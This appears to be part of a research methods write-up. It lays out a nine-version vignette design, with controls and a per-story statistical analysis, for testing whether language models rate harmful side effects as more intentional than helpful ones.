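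| Yu and colleagues | Excluded in the controlled stories, possible in the Reddit posts; no direct evidence | Possible with four answers; the tests on internal states allowed for it by only lowering a "high" and only raising a "none" |

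## Designs that separate stated intent from good and bad outcomes

To separate the influence of stated intent from that of the outcome, an experimenter needs a story in which the same event can end badly, make no difference or end well. Suppose Mara runs a laundry next to Joel's greenhouse. She moves a dryer vent to another wall, and warm air reaches a tray of Joel's seedlings. Depending on the species in the tray, the warmth kills 20 alpine seedlings that would have lived, slightly darkens the leaves of 20 hardy ones without changing their health or price, or saves 20 tropical ones that the cold would have killed.

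Mara's purpose varies independently of the species. She moves the vent either to affect the seedlings or to make room for a shelf, and in the second case she either knows about the effect or has no way of knowing. Crossing these three conditions with the three species gives nine versions.

| | Harmful | Neutral | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposed | Mara moves the vent in order to kill the seedlings. They die. | Mara moves the vent in order to darken the leaves. They darken. | Mara moves the vent in order to save the seedlings. They survive. |
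| Foreseen | She moves it for the shelf, knowing that the seedlings will die. They die. | She moves it for the shelf, knowing that the leaves will darken. They darken. | She moves it for the shelf, knowing that this will save the seedlings. They survive. |
| Unforeseen | She moves it for the shelf and cannot know about the effect. They die. | She moves it for the shelf and cannot know about the effect. They darken. | She moves it for the shelf and cannot know about the effect. They survive. |

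The middle row has the same structure as the chairman story. The other two rows contain clear cases, so they also show whether a model, especially a base model, can do the task at all.

Comparing two versions in the same column holds the outcome fixed. The purpose gap is the purposed rating minus the foreseen rating, and it isolates the effect of what Mara is trying to do. The foreseen rating minus the unforeseen rating isolates the effect of what she knows. Comparing two versions in the same row holds stated intent fixed and isolates the effect of valence. In the foreseen row, the harm rating minus the help rating is Δ. The interaction is the purpose gap for harm minus the purpose gap for help. Comparing purposed harm with foreseen help would change both stated intent and valence.

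Invented ratings from 0 to 10 show how to read the results.

| | Harmful | Neutral | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposed | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Foreseen | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Unforeseen | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The purpose gap is 3 for harm, 6 for the neutral outcome and 7 for help. Δ is 4 because, compared with the neutral version, harm raises the rating by 3 points and help lowers it by 1. The interaction is 3 − 7, or −4. In this invented model, valence changes the rating only when Mara foresees the effect without aiming at it. A model whose ratings didn't depend on her purpose or knowledge would give the same three ratings in every row.

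Yu and colleagues list further reasons for holding someone responsible, including practical control and obligation, and warn that these factors may not combine additively. Mara should therefore act freely in all nine versions and have the same duties to Joel in each.

### The same design across many stories

A result for Mara might depend on something specific to laundries or seedlings. In the first of four experiments in *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect* (Lau and Reisenzein, 2016), most participants did not call a bad side effect intentional in either of two scenarios. Someone who had tested only those two scenarios would have doubted that the effect exists.

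*Valence of agents and recipients moderates the side-effect effect* (Stewart, Kennedy and Haigh, 2022) provides a good model for a test with many stories. Its first experiment used 24 stories, each in four versions that combined a likable or unlikable agent with a helpful or harmful side effect. The 78 participants, all psychology students, read every story once, six in each version. Four lists rotated the versions across participants, so that each story appeared in all four. Participants rated blame or praise and then intention, from 0 to 6.

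Participants gave harmful side effects higher intention ratings than helpful ones, whether or not the agent was likable. They gave likable agents higher ratings than unlikable ones for helping but lower ratings for harming. The same people judged both kinds of side effect across 24 stories, so a difference between two groups of people or one odd story could not easily explain the results.

The second experiment, with 52 students and 24 new stories, varied who or what the side effect helped or harmed, such as disabled children or imprisoned murderers. Participants rated harm to a sympathetic recipient as more intentional than harm to an unsympathetic one, and help to an unsympathetic recipient as more intentional than help to a sympathetic one. They also rated harming an unsympathetic recipient as more intentional than helping a sympathetic one, although one could call both outcomes good.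 The asymmetry therefore doesn't depend only on whether the outcome is good overall. Harm to the recipient, or the word "harm" itself, also seems to raise intentionality ratings.

The nine-version design can use the same rotation for people. With 36 stories and nine lists, each person would read every story once and see four stories in each version. A language model doesn't need the rotation, since each version can be presented in a separate conversation that contains none of the others.

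Experimenters should write new stories, because Liu and colleagues have now put Knobe's two stories into a benchmark for language models, which gives future models another way to encounter them. One way to write new ones is to fill in templates, as Fränken and colleagues did to produce 400 test items from 50 scenarios. Experimenters can also collect stories from ordinary people. In *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015) had 131 people each invent three stories about a man doing something intentionally and three about a man doing something unintentionally. Most of the resulting 786 stories were about everyday life.

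Experimenters should borrow the settings of these stories but not their outcomes. Coders judged that 76% of the intentional actions had good consequences for the agent, while 73% of the unintentional ones had bad consequences. In stories that involved other people, the consequences for those people were bad in 35% of the intentional cases and 81% of the unintentional ones. The coders agreed only modestly on some of these judgments, but the pattern is strong. If used unchanged, the stories would confound intent with valence in the opposite direction from a test in which villains do harm and well-meaning people do good. Experimenters can use a setting such as forgetting an appointment once they write all nine versions of it.

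The choice of stories can also bias the result. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, recorded its hypotheses before running any model on the new items and had annotators who had seen no model output decide which items to keep. Both steps would suit this test. The study also excluded an item from a model's analysis if the model showed almost no preference on it. That makes sense for finding which parts of a model carry a preference, but here it would remove the stories without a harm–help gap and inflate the average gap.

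### Controls and what each rules out

Killing 20 seedlings may seem worse than saving 20 seems good. If so, part of Δ comes from this imbalance. To rule this out, the experimenter can have people rate descriptions of the outcomes that don't mention Mara, and adjust the number of seedlings until harm and help are rated equally far from neutral, perhaps with 20 deaths and 30 rescues. The model should also rate them, in a separate conversation, because its ratings may differ from people's.

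The outcomes should also seem equally probable in every version, because Nakamura (2014), in *Harming is more intentional than helping because it is more probable*, attributes the human asymmetry to a difference in how probable the two outcomes seem. A technician can give a 90% chance of the effect in every purposed and foreseen version. In the unforeseen versions, the narrator can give the reader the same figure and add that nobody knew it at the time. Nakamura (2015), in *Harm to Myself is not Intentional*, examined probability together with causal structure. The title suggests that it also matters who suffers the harm, so the seedlings belong to Joel in every version.

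The foreseen versions should describe Mara's attitude in identical words, such as "The seedlings played no part in her decision." They should also join the clauses about the shelf and the seedlings with "and", because a "but" in the harmful version could hint at disapproval. This rules out differences in wording as the cause of the gap, though readers may still infer different attitudes from the same sentence. Asking separately how much Mara wanted the effect would measure those inferences.

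It also helps if the narrator describes the attitude. Skulmowski and colleagues argue that the chairman is implausible because few executives would announce that they don't care about helping the environment, and that people may take odd cases less seriously. Stewart and colleagues had their agents say they were *unable* to be concerned with the side effect. The asymmetry remained, but all the mean intention ratings fell in the lower half of the scale. They could not tell whether this was due to the milder wording or to averaging over many stories. Either way, the ratings had room to rise, as a test of harm done on purpose requires.

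Mentions of the agent's job status or gender can vary freely between stories. In the preregistered experiments reported in Kennedy's *An open and reproducible investigation into the factors that influence judgements* (2025), merely mentioning these details did not change the side-effect effect. Power at work did affect blame, but participants blamed agents with little power more in one experiment and agents with a lot of power more in the next. Mara's power over Joel should therefore stay the same in all nine versions.

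Killing a neighbor's plants causes harm and breaks a norm. Four more foreseen versions can separate the two. Mara and Joel have an agreement that either lets her move the vent whatever happens to his plants or forbids her to move it at all, and the seedlings either die or survive. If the rating rises whenever she breaks the agreement, even when the seedlings survive, norm-breaking affects the rating independently of harm. If the seedlings' death still raises the rating when Joel has agreed to the risk, harm has an effect independent of that norm. *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* reports that the effect extends to some descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do, so the stories should also keep constant how common it is for laundries to vent towards a neighbor.

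Asking about intention before blame prevents a blame rating from influencing the intention rating. Asking each question in a separate conversation is better because it prevents influence in both directions. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends independent sessions for this reason. An extra set of runs with blame first would show how much the order matters and make the results comparable with human studies that used that order.

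To detect a lean towards "yes" or "no", the experimenter asks in one conversation whether Mara acted intentionally and in another whether she acted unintentionally. If *p* is the share of yes answers to the first question and *q* the share to the second, then

balanced score = (*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2

lean towards "yes" = (*p* + *q* − 1) / 2

A model that answers yes 12% of the time to both questions has a lean of −0.38 and a balanced score of 0.50, which means it is undecided. The lean can differ between versions, so each of the nine versions needs both questions. A low *p* with a low *q* could come from a lean toward "no" or from treating the foreseen effect as neither intentional nor unintentional, so the experimenter should report both shares.

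The order of the options needs balancing too. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) presented the options in a fixed order in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. In 129 of the 141 items they could classify, the option that raised the score came second, so a model that simply tended to pick the second option would have scored high. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) avoids this problem by running each agreement scale in both directions.

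The question should also use the same verb for every outcome, for example "Did Mara intentionally cause this change in the seedlings?" Otherwise, answers could differ merely because "intentionally harmed" sounds more natural than "intentionally helped".

A final question asks whether Mara moved the vent in order to affect the seedlings, for another reason while knowing it would affect them, or without knowing it would. Each row of the design has one correct answer, however one defines "intentionally". If the model answers correctly but still rates foreseen harm as more intentional than foreseen help, the difference isn't simply due to its missing Mara's stated purpose. A wrong answer doesn't justify dropping the story, because valence may have influenced that answer too. The experimenter should report how often the model answered correctly in each of the nine versions.

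### Analyzing stories instead of runs

The analysis starts by averaging the runs of each version of each story. Every story then has its own Δ and its own purpose gap, and the experimenter averages these over the stories. For *S* stories with *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the average Δ is

√(*τ*²/*S* + *σ*²/(*Sn*))

where *τ* is how much the true gap varies between stories and *σ* is how much the gap from a single pair of runs varies within a story. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose *τ* is 2 points and *σ* is 3, and the budget allows 360 runs of each version.

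| Stories | Runs per version of each story | Standard error of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 2.01 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.28 |
| 360 | 1 | 0.19 |

An experimenter who used one story and counted only the variation between runs would report a standard error of 0.16 instead of 2.01. Didenko and colleagues faced this problem when they ran each of 225 vignettes 30 times. Because the runs barely differed, treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made their standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

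A cumulative link mixed model can analyze the ratings without averaging them first. It treats the points on the scale as ordered categories and estimates how much the answers vary between stories. Stewart and colleagues used one that allowed for differences between participants and between stories. Runs of a language model are not equivalent to participants. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested whether some runs gave generally higher ratings than others across moral dilemmas, as some people would, and allowing for this did not improve the fit (*p* = 0.969). For the nine-version test, the statistical model must let both the average rating and the harm–help gap vary between stories, or it will overstate how well the gap generalizes.

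If the software gives access to the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the experimenter can use these instead of sampling, to detect differences that sampled answers hide. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 99.9% for harm done on purpose and 98% for harm that was only foreseen. If each version is run 25 times, there is more than a 50% chance that every answer will be yes, which would suggest that purpose makes no difference, even though the log odds are 6.9 and 3.9. However, Didenko and colleagues note that commercial services rarely provide these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on any reasoning the model writes before it answers, so experimenters still have to average over several runs of a reasoning model.

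The plan should also cover answers that never vary, which disrupted the analysis Park and colleagues had intended. The report should give the constant answer for each version and the number of stories in which it occurred. If all 36 stories produce "yes" for foreseen harm and "no" for foreseen help, the measured standard error is zero, but at 95% confidence, up to about 8% of similar stories could still be exceptions.

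### Whether to remove the effect or report it

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute whether the effect is a bias. If it is, correcting for it makes an evaluation of how well a model recognizes intent more accurate. But if moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action, the corrected score measures something narrower than ordinary judgment, closer to whether the agent acted for the sake of the outcome.

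Correcting the ratings is also difficult. In the invented ratings, Δ is 4. Subtracting 4 points from every harmful version would make foreseen harm match foreseen help at 2, but it would also lower purposed harm from 9 to 5, well below purposed help, though the two were originally rated equally. Correcting only the foreseen version avoids this and raises the purpose gap for harm from 3 to 7. But that 7 is only an estimate of what the gap would be if valence didn't affect the model's answers.

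Reporting the purpose gap for each outcome, Δ and the nine means is useful on both views. A reader who considers the effect a bias can treat the 4-point Δ as the size of the error and use the neutral outcome's purpose gap of 6 as a measure undistorted by harm or help. A reader who considers it correct usage can compare the Δ of 4 with people's Δ on the same stories. The human ratings in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* can't be used for this comparison because they come from different stories. Reporting these figures is a better default than reporting only a corrected score, because readers can calculate a corrected score from the nine means but not the reverse.

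The choice among descriptions is a safer target than the word "intentionally" for training a model to recognize intent, because both sides can agree on what Mara was trying to do.

### Costs and remaining doubts

With nine versions each, 36 stories become 324 texts. Two phrasings and two option orders turn these into 1,296 prompts, and running each prompt ten times produces 12,960 answers. Questions about blame and norm-breaking versions of the stories would add more. Collecting these answers is affordable for most models, but writing and checking the stories takes much longer. Human participants would also need around half an hour for 36 stories, since those in the first experiment by Stewart and colleagues took about 21 minutes for 24. Thirty-six stories are enough to detect only large effects. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points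 typically takes about 1,000 items.

Some stories become strange when the outcome is the agent's purpose. People seldom move a vent to darken a neighbor's leaves, and someone who does it to kill the neighbor's plants seems to need a motive. Without one, the story is less plausible, but adding a quarrel gives readers information that the foreseen version lacks. The purpose gap between the two versions may therefore partly reflect the strangeness or the quarrel. Using different motives in different stories reduces the risk that one of them drives the result, but doesn't remove it.

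Comparing models with people also assumes that both use the rating scale in the same way. Lin calls for evidence of this before anyone interprets a difference between their averages. If a model uses mostly 0, 5 and 10, its Δ of 4 and a human Δ of 3 might reflect the same judgments. The purposed and unforeseen rows help a little, since they show how much of the scale models and people use for clear cases.

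A model that has learned about the side-effect effect from research papers could recognize the structure even in new stories and answer accordingly. Rewording the stories can't rule this out, because the test depends on that structure. Once published, the new stories may also enter the training data of later models, so some should stay private.

The design can establish that harm raises a model's intention rating when purpose, knowledge, severity and wording stay the same. It can't identify the cause, because word use in the training text and later finetuning could each produce the same nine means.
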